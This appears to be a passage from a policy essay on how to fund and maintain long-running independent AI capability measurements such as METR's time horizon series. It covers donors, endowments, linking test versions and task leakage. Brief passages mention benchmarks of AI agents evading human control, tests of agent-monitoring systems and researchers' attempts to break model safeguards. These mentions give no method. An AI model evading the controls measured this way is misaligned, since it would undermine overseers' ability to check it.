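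Paying customers can still lose access. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes an open letter from researchers who feared that companies would ban their accounts or take legal action over unapproved safety tests. They asked for a "safe harbor" to protect responsible testing. In September 2026, evaluators were still asking for protection from retaliation, in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. The risk is probably smaller for ordinary capability tests than for attempts to break a model's safeguards, but cybersecurity tasks could easily trigger an automatic ban.

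A rule could also require every large developer to provide enough free tokens for one complete measurement of each major release. Developers would have no right to cancel the tokens after a bad result. The allowance would have to grow with the length of the tasks, and the keeper would pay for its staff's everyday use of models from its own budget.

Legal powers are the only safeguard that can secure access to models a company refuses to share. The European AI Office can demand access under the AI Act and appoint outside experts to evaluate models, so an independent keeper could in principle do this work without a company's goodwill. The Office would decide when to call on the keeper and what the keeper could publish, and the law's confidentiality rules would still protect trade secrets. A keeper could use this access to check whether unreleased models were diverging from the public trend,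 while continuing to buy access to the models in its main series.

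## Philanthropic grants and endowments

Philanthropy already pays for much of the independent measurement of AI capabilities. METR and Epoch AI rely mainly on donations, and so far no levy or legal mandate guarantees either of them an income. A donor can act much faster than a legislature and doesn't need to agree on a formula with anyone, but can also stop giving at any time.

### Who gives, and how much

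Epoch AI lists its larger donations since 2022, and the stated sums come to $50.1m. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8m of this, or 96%, in nine grants, and seven other donors gave the remaining $2.2m. Coefficient Giving's latest grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7m, or 45% of the total. Epoch AI already depended on Coefficient Giving before that grant, for 93% of the money listed up to then.

The total leaves out gifts below $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size towards a FrontierMath pilot, and all income from contracts. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 80% if this missing income came to about $9.8m, and to half if it came to $45.6m. Contracts might conceivably have brought in $9.8m, but $45.6m would contradict Epoch's statement that most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

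Only $3.4m of Coefficient Giving's money is marked for a particular purpose, such as computing or a tracker of data centres. The rest appears to be core funding, so Epoch can decide how much to spend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and outsiders can't work out from the list what the index costs.

METR has a much wider set of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, several people from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many people's gifts. But its donor list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell whether any one of these donors provides 5% of METR's income or half.

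In October 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings together foundations and wealthy individuals to fund large projects, committed about $38m to Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17m, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. RAND (2024) described a plan to develop evaluation methods and test each new generation of leading AI systems before release. Neither METR nor RAND mentioned a long-term trend line. METR published its first time horizons five months later, so a broad grant probably helped to start a series of measurements that no donor had asked for.

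In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced "commitments of around $71 million" over the previous six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* mistakenly doubles this figure to $142m a year and calls it a large budget. Donors may have pledged the money for several years of work, and the next six months could bring in far less. Donors may also be unable to pay what they pledged. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

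ARC Prize is an example of funding from many small donors. ARC Prize Foundation's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists 26 gifts with stated sums, totaling $713,500. The largest, $100,000 from Google, is 14% of the total. ARC Prize could survive losing any one of these donors, but all 26 gifts together would fund only about a month of a series that costs $8m a year.

### When staff are scarcer than money

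METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR was short of people, not money. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that she would ideally like METR to be many times larger. She said METR could raise the money for this, but there weren't enough qualified researchers.

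The change was recent, as METR was still seeking money for all its main lines of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Business Standard presents the $71m as arriving after the interview, but METR was counting from mid-February, which means much of the money had probably come in earlier.

If METR paid all 35 people its top advertised salary, its wage bill would be $17.6m a year, and $71m would cover it for four years. Computing, contractors and new staff would use up the money sooner. Even so, METR wasn't short of money in August 2026, and it is no longer accurate to call independent AI measurement simply underfunded.

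But in the same month METR's time horizon page still listed several well-known models that it hadn't measured. METR had raised the $71m for a broad programme of risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, tests of the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents, and research on AI that speeds up its own development. When a few dozen researchers have to cover all of this, they will usually put an incident at a leading company ahead of a routine measurement, so the time horizon series can fall behind even when the organisation is well funded. A donor who wants the series kept up to date could pay for staff who work only on it. Much of this work, such as restarting failed runs, repairing tasks and recruiting people for human baselines, doesn't require the researchers who are hardest to find.

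The shortage of people also depends partly on money. METR's president, Chris Painter, said in the interview that METR's salaries are close to those at AI companies but that it can't offer shares. He thought more company employees might join if there were a settled system of regulation. Settled funding would probably help too, since an engineer with a secure and well-paid job has to consider what happens when a two-year grant runs out.

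Some hiring moves skilled people between organisations in this small field without adding to their number. METR's staff now include Jean-Stanislas Denain, a lead author on the paper behind Epoch's index, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to run grantmaking on AI risk at Coefficient Giving. Both already understood the subject, but two other organisations lost them. Training newcomers takes longer but gives the field more skilled people. METR told donors in its June 2026 report that their support had helped it hire researchers from leading doctoral programmes and turn some of its best contractors into permanent staff.

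METR's fundraising success also doesn't show that a less famous organisation could do the same. Someone starting a second time horizon series to check METR's results, as NOAA's carbon dioxide measurements checked Keeling's, would have no well-known chart to show donors. Barnes still thinks that a sensible society would spend a larger share of its AI investment on governance, evaluation and research into risks.

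### Grants of six months to two years

A new organisation will probably have to start with a project grant. In its 2025 call for work on AI evaluations, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) expected to make grants of $0.2m to $5m over six months to two years. In 2023 it offered grants of $0.3m to $3m over the same periods for tests of AI agents.

These terms suit a team that wants to build a benchmark, publish it and move on, but they are a poor match for a long series. Even $5m over two years is only $2.5m a year, less than a third of the annual cost of the $8m series. In the earlier example, in which the time horizon doubled every four months, a two-year series also contained only an eighth as much information about the trend as a four-year series would. And a team that spent $540,000 timing people on week-long tasks at the start would need about $35m to repeat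 the work at the frontier two years later, when tasks would be 64 times as long.

Short grants can add up to long support if the funder keeps renewing them. Coefficient Giving made grants to Epoch in 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, never more than 18 months apart. The $8.5m it gave in April 2025 was about $5.7m a year until the next large grant. At that rate, the $22.7m from October 2026 would last four years, though Epoch may well plan to grow. Epoch has therefore done better than Keeling did in his worst years. But in 2022 it couldn't have known that the renewals would come, so it couldn't have promised a researcher a job lasting until 2026.

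A rolling grant is one way to give an organisation time to replace a funder that leaves. The funder could promise $5m a year for three years, then add another year each time one ended. If it decided not to add a year, the organisation would still have two years and $10m left while it looked for another funder. A funder that intended to renew anyway would spend nothing extra, but it would lose the freedom to move the money quickly to a new priority.

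Donors also free-ride on one another. When Barnes appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a reader replied that METR did great work but probably wasn't the best choice for individuals. The reader argued that large grantmakers can often give only to ordinary charities, so an individual's money might do more good at groups those grantmakers can't support. This is sensible advice for one person, but if everyone follows it, the large grantmakers end up paying for nearly everything. The problem is worse for Epoch, because someone considering a $10,000 gift may suspect that it will only save Coefficient Giving $10,000.

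### The size of an endowment

An endowment ends the need for renewals. A donor gives a large sum once, and the organisation invests it and lives on the returns. If the series costs *C* in its first year, costs grow at a rate *g* and investments earn *r*, both after inflation, the sum required to pay for it forever is

C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = C/(r − g)

An endowment must hold enough today to cover every future year's costs, with the first bill due a year from now. If a basic series costs $5m a year, the endowment earns 4% and costs don't grow, it must hold $5m/0.04, or $125m. If costs grow by 3% a year, it must hold $5m/(0.04 − 0.03), or $500m. If costs grow as fast as the investments, every future year requires as much money today as the first, and no endowment is large enough.

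The alternative is a fund that the organisation spends completely over a fixed period. For ten years, the sum is

C/(r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))¹⁰]

or 10C/(1 + r) when *g* and *r* are equal. The table compares the two for a series that costs $5m in the first year, with a 4% return.

| Annual growth in costs | Permanent endowment | Ten-year fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $125m | $41m |
| 3% | $500m | $46m |
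| 4% | No sum is enough | $48m |
| 20% | No sum is enough | $99m |
| 50% | No sum is enough | $413m |

The size of a permanent endowment is very sensitive to small changes in cost growth because most of the money is for the distant future. The ten-year fund hardly needs to be larger when cost growth rises from zero to 4%, and it is cheaper at every growth rate for which a permanent endowment is possible. A donor who expects the next decade of AI to matter most has little reason to pay an extra $84m to cover the years after it.

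Neither would let an organisation keep timing people on the longest tasks that AI can do, because the cost of a new task set would grow eightfold in a year, far beyond anything in the table. An endowment is better suited to costs that are fairly stable, such as those of a small permanent staff, the archive of tasks and results, and the software. If these came to $2m a year, the endowment would have to be $50m, or about $67m if salaries grew 1% a year faster than prices. The organisation would still have to raise money for new tasks, but a failed application would no longer threaten the whole record.

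Investment returns vary from year to year, and early losses do the most damage. Suppose the $125m endowment lost a fifth of its value just after the donor set it up and then earned 4% a year. If the organisation kept spending $5m a year, the money would run out after about 41 years. It would have to cut its spending to $4m a year to make the endowment last indefinitely.

### Rothamsted's wheat fields

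The best precedent is the Lawes Agricultural Trust. In 1843 John Bennet Lawes, a landowner who had just started a fertiliser business, began an experiment with the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert at Rothamsted, his estate in Hertfordshire. They grew wheat on a field called Broadbalk and gave each strip a different fertiliser or none. Farm staff and scientists have grown wheat there every year since. Lawes sold the business in 1872 and set up the trust in 1889 with £100,000 to continue the experiments after his death in 1900.

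The long record had uses that Lawes couldn't have foreseen. In 1919 Rothamsted hired Ronald Fisher to analyse decades of its results, and he developed many of the methods of modern statistics there. In 2005 scientists published a study of DNA from wheat samples that Rothamsted had stored since the 1840s. They found that the balance between two fungal diseases had followed the rise and fall of sulphur dioxide pollution. A funder that reviewed the experiment every two years for new discoveries could have closed it at many points before then.

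The endowment kept the experiments going but soon wasn't enough. At an interest rate of 3%, £100,000 would have produced £3,000 a year, and British prices more than doubled between 1914 and 1920. Rothamsted had already been receiving government grants since about 1911. The trust also didn't own the estate and needed a public appeal in 1934 to buy it. A government research council now pays much of the cost of the experiments, and the trust still helps.

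Rothamsted's costs were also much easier to predict than those of AI measurement. The same field could be used every year, and ploughing a strip takes about the same work after 50 harvests as after one. Lawes's money lasted long enough for the state to see that the record was worth funding. An AI endowment could also aim to lead to state funding, but the state would have to take over sooner.

### Donors who worry about AI

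Many of the donors behind AI measurement think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and this affects what gets measured. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy would fund a new benchmark only if it tested AI agents on abilities that could plausibly contribute to a global catastrophe. Its priorities were AI research itself, hacking, adapting to hostile environments, and evading human control. A benchmark of ordinary office work would have been unlikely to qualify, although many more people would be interested in the results.

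The second strand of the same call covered more general research on how different capabilities grow and whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, as long as the findings might apply to dangerous abilities. The 2023 call asked for tests on which scores would rise gradually, which is also necessary for plotting a trend. Its stated aim was to bring sceptics and worried experts closer together, with low scores reassuring the worried experts and high scores concerning the sceptics.

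Even if donors mean well, an organisation might choose tasks on which AI is improving quickly because it expects its donors to find the results important. METR's early focus on software, where progress is fast and easy to check, is consistent with this kind of bias, but its November 2026 results, which show AI lagging on work that calls for judgement, are not. Outsiders have also re-analysed METR's data without its donors' money, and their work is better evidence about bias than any organisation's statement of its values. Epoch AI, for example, says that its staff are divided over whether further AI progress will be good for the world and that it takes no position on policy.

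Worried donors might also decide that measurement is dangerous, since developers can use a good test to improve their models. Open Philanthropy considered this before its 2023 call and concluded that the benefits were greater. Epoch accepts that some of its projects may advance AI. If Coefficient Giving reached the opposite conclusion, Epoch could lose nearly all its donations at once, even if its work were excellent. METR's wider range of donors reduces this risk, though less so if many of them share the same worries and read the same arguments.

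Individual donors can gain influence even when an organization has many of them. The ARC Prize Foundation tells potential donors that some may join advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for its next benchmark, and that large contributors may be invited onto its board. Google, its largest listed sponsor, makes models that ARC Prize tests. There is no sign that Google has used its gift to gain this kind of influence, but offering donors these roles is unwise. ARC Prize's arrangement threatens its survival less than Epoch's dependence on one foundation does, but it gives donors a more direct way to influence the benchmark.

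### Donors and keepers who own AI shares

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, had a hidden financial link to the company. Protos reported the claim without checking it. According to its summary, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz holds a stake in Anthropic through a nonprofit. Bass claims that this wealth helps fund Coefficient Giving and the Good Ventures Foundation, and that they in turn support METR. Protos also published a reader's observation that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

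Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving. METR's public list of funders names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, so it doesn't rule out funding from either. METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which an evaluator working to protect Anthropic's share price would have avoided doing.

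The replies don't fully remove the conflict of interest. Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7bn at the company's May valuation of $965bn. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation up to $77m, more than all the commitments METR raised in six months. A foundation can care about such a loss even if its founder gains nothing personally, because it would have less to give away. The concern applies more clearly to Epoch than to METR, since Coefficient Giving is by far Epoch's largest donor and Good Ventures has long been Coefficient Giving's main funder.

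Excluding every donor with AI investments would be expensive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which appears on both Epoch's and METR's donor lists, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. People who took AI seriously early were more likely both to invest in it and to worry about it. A more practical policy would be to publish each large donor's AI holdings beside the size of the gift, and to limit how much of the budget any one donor can provide. Epoch already publishes gift sizes and METR already has a variety of donors, so each could adopt the other's practice.

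The people who run a series can deal with their own shares more simply, by selling them. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, says she sold all her shares in the company to reduce real or perceived conflicts with METR's work.

An endowment would reduce the donor's influence, because a donor who has permanently given the money away can't withdraw it after a bad result. Lawes had left the fertiliser trade 17 years before he endowed the experiments that tested its products. But an endowment also makes the organisation that holds it an investor. Epoch defends its holdings in AI and semiconductor companies partly by arguing that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This makes sense in principle, since fast AI progress would raise both the value of those shares and the cost of measurement, but the protection is small. If a $125m endowment held a tenth of its money in AI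 shares and they tripled, it would gain $25m, which at 4% would pay for only $1m a year of extra work.

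## Keeping results comparable when tests or keepers change

An endowed keeper could measure every new model for 20 years and still not have a usable trend. If it changes its tasks, its testing software or the people who judge doubtful runs, results may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI capabilities. No set of tasks lasts, so the keeper has to measure how each change affects results while it still has both the old and new versions.

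### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

When METR replaced the first version of its time horizon measurement with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The time horizon grows about tenfold in a year if it doubles every 109 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89. Both estimates use mostly the same AI models, so nearly all of the difference comes from the change in measurement.

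METR had changed the tasks and the software together. It removed and repaired faulty tasks and added 73 from its own HCAST collection that had since passed its quality checks, so only 102 of the 228 tasks carried over unchanged. METR lists both estimates for seven models. The last column below converts each change into doublings.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change in doublings |
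| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

The new version stretched the scale, lowering the estimates for the two oldest models and raising them for the five newer ones. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average change is only −0.06 doublings even though the versions disagree. In a straight-line fit to the seven pairs, one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.26 on the new one. METR's two doubling times since 2023, 165 and 131 days, have the same ratio.

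METR attributes the changes in individual horizons mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and says the new software contributed relatively little. It doesn't split the 20 days among these causes, and the split would depend on which change is counted first. Moving o3 to the new software cut its horizon from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks, but raised it from 116 to 119 on the new ones. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the software can't explain why that model's horizon fell by a third.

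The software may still have affected the trend more than it affected a typical model. METR ran five models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, on the old tasks with both systems. A line fitted to those results against release dates gives a doubling time of about 122 days with the old software and 105 with the new, a fall of 14%, compared with 19% for METR's whole revision. Five models are too few to be conclusive, and much of the fall comes from GPT-4o, the oldest, whose horizon changed by only a minute when METR compared the two systems on the new tasks. The new tasks were probably the main cause, but the software could account for several of the 20 days.

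METR also notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval, but acknowledges that this is weak reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely different set of tasks and the two versions share many. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A keeper could reduce this problem by fixing the mix of subjects at each task length before anyone writes a new task.

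Changes to the calculation can also change the results. In March 2026 METR removed a mistaken term from its curve fitting, which lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% (about 0.3 doublings) for recent models and by less for older ones. It could recalculate the whole series because it had kept the result of every run.

In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The failures had made the fitted curve too shallow, which moved the point of 50% success towards longer tasks. An adaptive test that skipped easy tasks to save money might therefore give different horizons from the full test, and its keeper would have to measure the difference before switching.

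### The November 2026 suite

METR's next version added longer and more open-ended tasks to the old suite. Tasks that appear in both versions link the two, because a model's results on them don't depend on which version is current. But the best models now complete most of the shared tasks, so these tasks are least useful for measuring the models at the end of the trend line. The new horizons for those models depend on the added tasks and on how accurately METR knows the length of those tasks.

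Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Fithian therefore recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. These plots can show whether tasks keep getting harder for AI as they get longer for people. If the added tasks included another range of lengths over which difficulty barely rose, a small improvement in a model could look like several doublings of its time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on time horizon diagnostics with the November results. It also helps to compare each model's horizon on both versions of the suite, as in the table above.

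The judgement tasks need a different kind of link, because METR's staff decided whether the evaluations that models designed were useful, and next year's staff may be more or less strict. METR could keep this year's designs and mix some of them, unlabelled, into next year's. If the new judges rated the old designs more highly than this year's judges had, METR would know that its standard had become more lenient.

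### Linking two versions

Linking starts with the choice of models to run on both versions. They should come from several companies and cover a wide range of ability, because the GPT-4 results show how different the shift can be at the two ends. None of them should fail or pass nearly everything on either version. The keeper then runs them with the same software and the same limits on time and tokens, and calculates each model's change in doublings. For *m* models, the average shift and its standard error are

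d = (1/m) Σ [log₂(new hᵢ) − log₂(old hᵢ)]

SE = s / √m

where *hᵢ* is model *i*'s time horizon and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes. METR's comparison of the two software systems on the old tasks provides a real example. The five changes were −0.62, +0.08, −0.27, +0.43 and −0.10 doublings. They average −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.39 and a standard error of 0.17, so the keeper couldn't be confident that the software had shifted the average at all.

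Before applying one shift to every model, the keeper should plot each model's change in horizon against its old horizon. If the changes rise or fall with the old horizon, as they did between METR's first two versions, the keeper also needs to correct for that pattern, because shifting every model by the average change will give the wrong trend.

The error of each link then stays in the series. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

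total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₖ²)

If four links each have an independent error of 0.3 doublings, their combined error is √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about two months of progress. If all four errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 1.2 doublings, or more than four months. This could happen if each new suite had a larger share of tasks that a computer can mark, where AI improves fastest.

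METR's first two versions lasted about ten months each. At that rate, four links would span 40 months, in which the horizon would double about 11 times. An error of 0.6 doublings would put the measured doubling time between 3.4 and 3.8 months, which is accurate enough for most purposes. A single link in the middle of the past year would distort a recent trend more, because the horizon doubles only 3.3 times in a year. An error of 0.3 doublings would then give a range of 3.3 to 4.0 months. Models measured with one version are therefore a better guide to a recent change of pace, even if there are fewer of them.

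The keeper has to link each version of a test to the next during the short time when both are still hard for some models. Errors accumulate over successive links. Linking every version directly to the first would prevent this, but it rarely works for AI because any model that can do some of the newest tasks already scores near the maximum on the oldest.

### How American school tests keep a trend

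The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal programme that tests samples of American pupils, handles this problem with two sets of tests. Its long-term trend tests, for pupils aged 9, 13 and 17, go back to 1971 in reading and 1973 in mathematics. They can stay much the same because a separate set, the main assessment, follows changes in what schools teach.

The programme's reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell implausibly far between 1984 and 1986. The testing contractor had changed the timing of the test and the arrangement of its questions. In 1988 it gave the 1984 and 1986 versions to comparable random samples of pupils and found that these small changes explained much of the fall. Albert Beaton, one of the researchers who investigated, concluded that a test used to measure change should itself stay the same.

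Officials eventually had to modernise the trend tests. In 2004 they ran a bridge study, randomly assigning pupils to the old version or the new one. The two groups were alike, so a difference between their average scores had to come from the tests. The old version connected the 2004 results to those from the 1970s, and the new version became the starting point for later years. The main assessment used the same method when it moved from paper to tablets in 2017.

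The keeper of an AI test can do this with far fewer test-takers, because a fresh copy of a model has no memory of the first version, unlike a pupil who took both. But the school programme can take years to prepare a bridge, since next year's nine-year-olds will read about as well as this year's. AI models may become too capable for the old version to measure before the new one is ready.

The programme publishes some of its questions after each round and keeps others secret so it can reuse them. It also separates decisions about what to measure from the measuring itself. The National Assessment Governing Board, which Congress created in 1988, sets the policy and the testing schedule, and the National Center for Education Statistics runs the tests. The board's members include governors, state legislators, teachers and testing experts.

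None of this protected the trend from cuts. Budget pressure postponed the tests planned for 2016, which left a gap of eight years after 2012. The pandemic then stopped the 2020 test of 17-year-olds, and in February 2025 the Education Department cancelled the one due that spring, so the latest trend result for that age is from 2012. In March the department cut the statistics centre's staff from about 100 to a handful. In April the governing board dropped around a dozen future tests but kept the main reading and mathematics tests that the law requires. The board had the authority to choose which tests to keep, but it had no money of its own to pay for the rest.

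### When companies withdraw old models

The keeper of an AI record can fill a gap by testing the models it missed, but only while it can still run them. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from its first version. Some of the rest were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that gives a model its tools.

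METR reused the old estimates for those three models, so the trend lines in both versions share their first three points, which strongly influence the slope. Both versions gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but this match is weaker confirmation than it looks because reusing the estimates produced part of it.

METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and o1-preview shortly before OpenAI withdrew those models, which it could do because the tasks were ready in time. A keeper could do this routinely, running a model on every draft task it has whenever a company announces that it will retire the model. This should include tasks that no one has been timed on yet, because the keeper can still time people a year later but can't run the model once it is withdrawn.

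Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a more lasting solution. A keeper that stores a copy of one and records its settings can run it on every future version of the test. These models usually trail the best closed ones, so they are more useful for linking the lower part of the scale than the top. Companies could also give keepers access to retired models for a few weeks each year. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes such access possible but doesn't grant it.

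### When tasks leak into training data

Once a task is public, an AI company may train a model on it, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. Models trained before publication can't have benefited, so such training raises only newer models' scores and makes the trend look steeper than it is.

About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, with a request that nobody train on them. When METR recalculated its results without these tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from almost 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. The difference is about 0.7 doublings, or nearly three months of progress at METR's recent rate.

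Most of it came from RE-Bench, a set of public research-engineering problems in METR's suite. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% on each. Either a leak or a real improvement could explain this jump. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, and METR suspects that the result mostly reflects how much a handful of long tasks can matter. That explanation is plausible, but METR would have had better evidence if it had kept some similar problems private.

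Private tasks can leak as well. Each time a keeper tests a closed model, it sends the tasks to the company's computers. A promise not to retain the data reduces the risk, but the keeper can't easily check that the company has deleted it. The safest tasks are those the keeper has never run on an outside company's model. If a new model did much better on the regular tasks than on a reserve of unused ones of similar difficulty, the keeper would have reason to suspect a leak. Each use makes the reserve less valuable, and its tasks eventually become too easy for new models, so the keeper has to refill it with longer ones.

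### Two trackers that stopped

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, began collecting published AI results in June 2017. Peter Eckersley, then its chief computer scientist, led the work with Yomna Nasser. They put results on problems ranging from image recognition to video games into an open notebook, which outsiders could correct and extend. Eckersley left for another organisation in 2018, and updates dwindled. His departure is a likely explanation, but EFF doesn't seem to have announced an end to the project or given a reason for it.

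Papers with Code, a website that began in 2018, did similar work on a much larger scale. It matched research papers with their code and kept tables of the best results on thousands of benchmarks, using EFF's figures as one of its early sources. Its team joined Facebook in December 2019. Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed the site in July 2025 with little public explanation and sent visitors to an archive of its data on GitHub. The AI platform Hugging Face launched a replacement with Meta's support, which listed popular new papers and their code but at first didn't continue the benchmark tables.

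Meta could certainly have afforded to keep the site open, so it is unlikely to have closed it for lack of money. The data from both projects survived because their creators had made the data free to copy. But even with copies of the tables available, no one is responsible for adding new results. Neither project ran the tests whose results it recorded, so the archives also can't show whether a surprising score came from a better model or a mistake in the paper.

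Free copying works less well as a succession plan for a series like METR's, because most of the tasks are private. METR publishes its results and code, with its first two versions side by side, but an outsider couldn't use them to measure a new model without the private tasks. Before closing, the keeper has to choose someone to receive those tasks.

### What a funding agreement should pay for

Overlap runs are easy to cut from a budget because they produce no news about new models. An agreement should therefore set money aside for them and require the keeper to finish them before retiring the old version. If the old results exist and only the tasks have changed, running five models six times on each of 228 new tasks takes 6,840 runs. These would cost about $68,000 at $10 a run and $684,000 at $100. The keeper should also be able to spend some of this money at short notice when a company announces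 that it will soon withdraw a model.

Reserved tasks also need their own funding, because they cost as much to build as any others and may sit unused for a year. The agreement should specify who owns them. A funder that owned the tasks, as OpenAI owned its FrontierMath problems, could block their transfer to a new keeper.

Archived transcripts, the full records of what a model did in each run, let a keeper correct old results when it discovers a scoring error or changes its rules on cheating. A table of passes and failures isn't enough for this. If the average transcript were ten megabytes, 1,368 runs would fill about 14 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Most of the cost would be labour, since someone has to keep the records readable and protect the private tasks they contain. A university library could hold a second, encrypted copy. Contracts with AI companies would have to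 allow this copy and let a successor read the records.

The named successor should agree in advance to take over the tasks, software and archive, and the funder should hold back enough money for both organisations to measure the same models for several months. To make the handover safer, the successor could practise each year by repeating two of the keeper's measurements without seeing the results first, at a computing cost of about $27,000 at $10 a run or $274,000 at $100. After four years there would be eight pairs of results. If the differences within those pairs varied as much as METR's did when it changed software, eight pairs would be enough to estimate the average difference between the two organisations to within about 0.14 doublings, or roughly two weeks of progress.

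## A combined funding plan with a worked budget

Overlap runs, reserved tasks and a trained successor all need steady money, and most kinds of payer have at some point stopped funding a long series. The organisation running a series can protect itself by combining several kinds of payer. In this plan, four payers support one time horizon series run by an independent nonprofit. The figures are illustrative. Some inputs have a source, but the number of staff, each payer's share and the size of the reserve are judgements.

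### The budget

| Item | Annual cost | What it buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks and human baselines | $2.2m | 30 new tasks of 160 hours, with three baselines each |
| Staff | $5.0m | 20 people at $250,000 each |
| Model runs | $1.0m | Tests of about 12 models at list price |
| Archive and outside audit | $0.3m | Storage, and repeat measurements by the successor |
| Total | $8.5m | |

At the earlier wage of $150 an hour, the baselines would cost $2.16m if every attempt succeeded. If a third of attempts failed, the same sum would cover them at $100 an hour. The keeper's own staff would build the 30 tasks, which would take 2,400 hours at 80 hours each. IFP reports that a benchmark called TheAgentCompany took 3,000 person-hours and nearly $1m in labour, or about $330 an hour, so such skilled work can cost twice the wage assumed here.

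AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies, provides a comparison for the staff costs. According to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a summary of a Fortune report, AVERI wants $13m to fund 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person a year, presumably including other costs, compared with $425,000 in this plan. The $250,000 is low for engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, and every extra $50,000 per person would add $1m to the budget.

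Twenty people are comfortably enough to run one series. At the rates assumed earlier, measuring 12 models a year would take fewer than two people, and building 30 tasks would take just over one. The rest would recruit contractors, repair tasks, maintain the software, look for cheating, protect private data and deal with subscribers. METR ran a much wider programme with about 35 employees.

The budget for model runs is the tightest, because six runs on each of the 30 long tasks could cost $5.2m a year at the earlier price of $2,400 a run. One run on each would cost $864,000 and leave about $11,000 per model for the shorter tasks. By the earlier calculation, the standard error of the success rate would be about 18% larger than with six runs.

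### Who pays, and why

A public core grant would provide 40% of the budget, or $3.4m a year, because many of the people who benefit will never subscribe. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that project grants can support a good single evaluation but are poorly suited to sustaining the permanent organisation that repeated evaluation needs, and calls for multi-year funding for institutes in Africa. A five-year grant at this level would cover about two-thirds of the payroll. Keeping the grant below half the budget would make it harder for one government to end the series, and several governments could share the cost.

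AI companies would pay 25%, or $2.1m, through a compulsory levy. The levy could use the threshold that Anthropic (2026) suggests for safety rules in its Advanced AI Framework. This covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn on AI research and development. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Split equally among five companies, the levy would be $425,000 each, about 0.04% of a $1bn research budget. Anthropic, a likely payer, also supports pooled funding for evaluators in its framework.

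The companies could afford much more, but a keeper that got most of its income from the levy would be vulnerable to their lobbying. The levy doesn't exist yet, and if the law creating it took two years to pass, covering the missing money would use a third of the plan's reserve.

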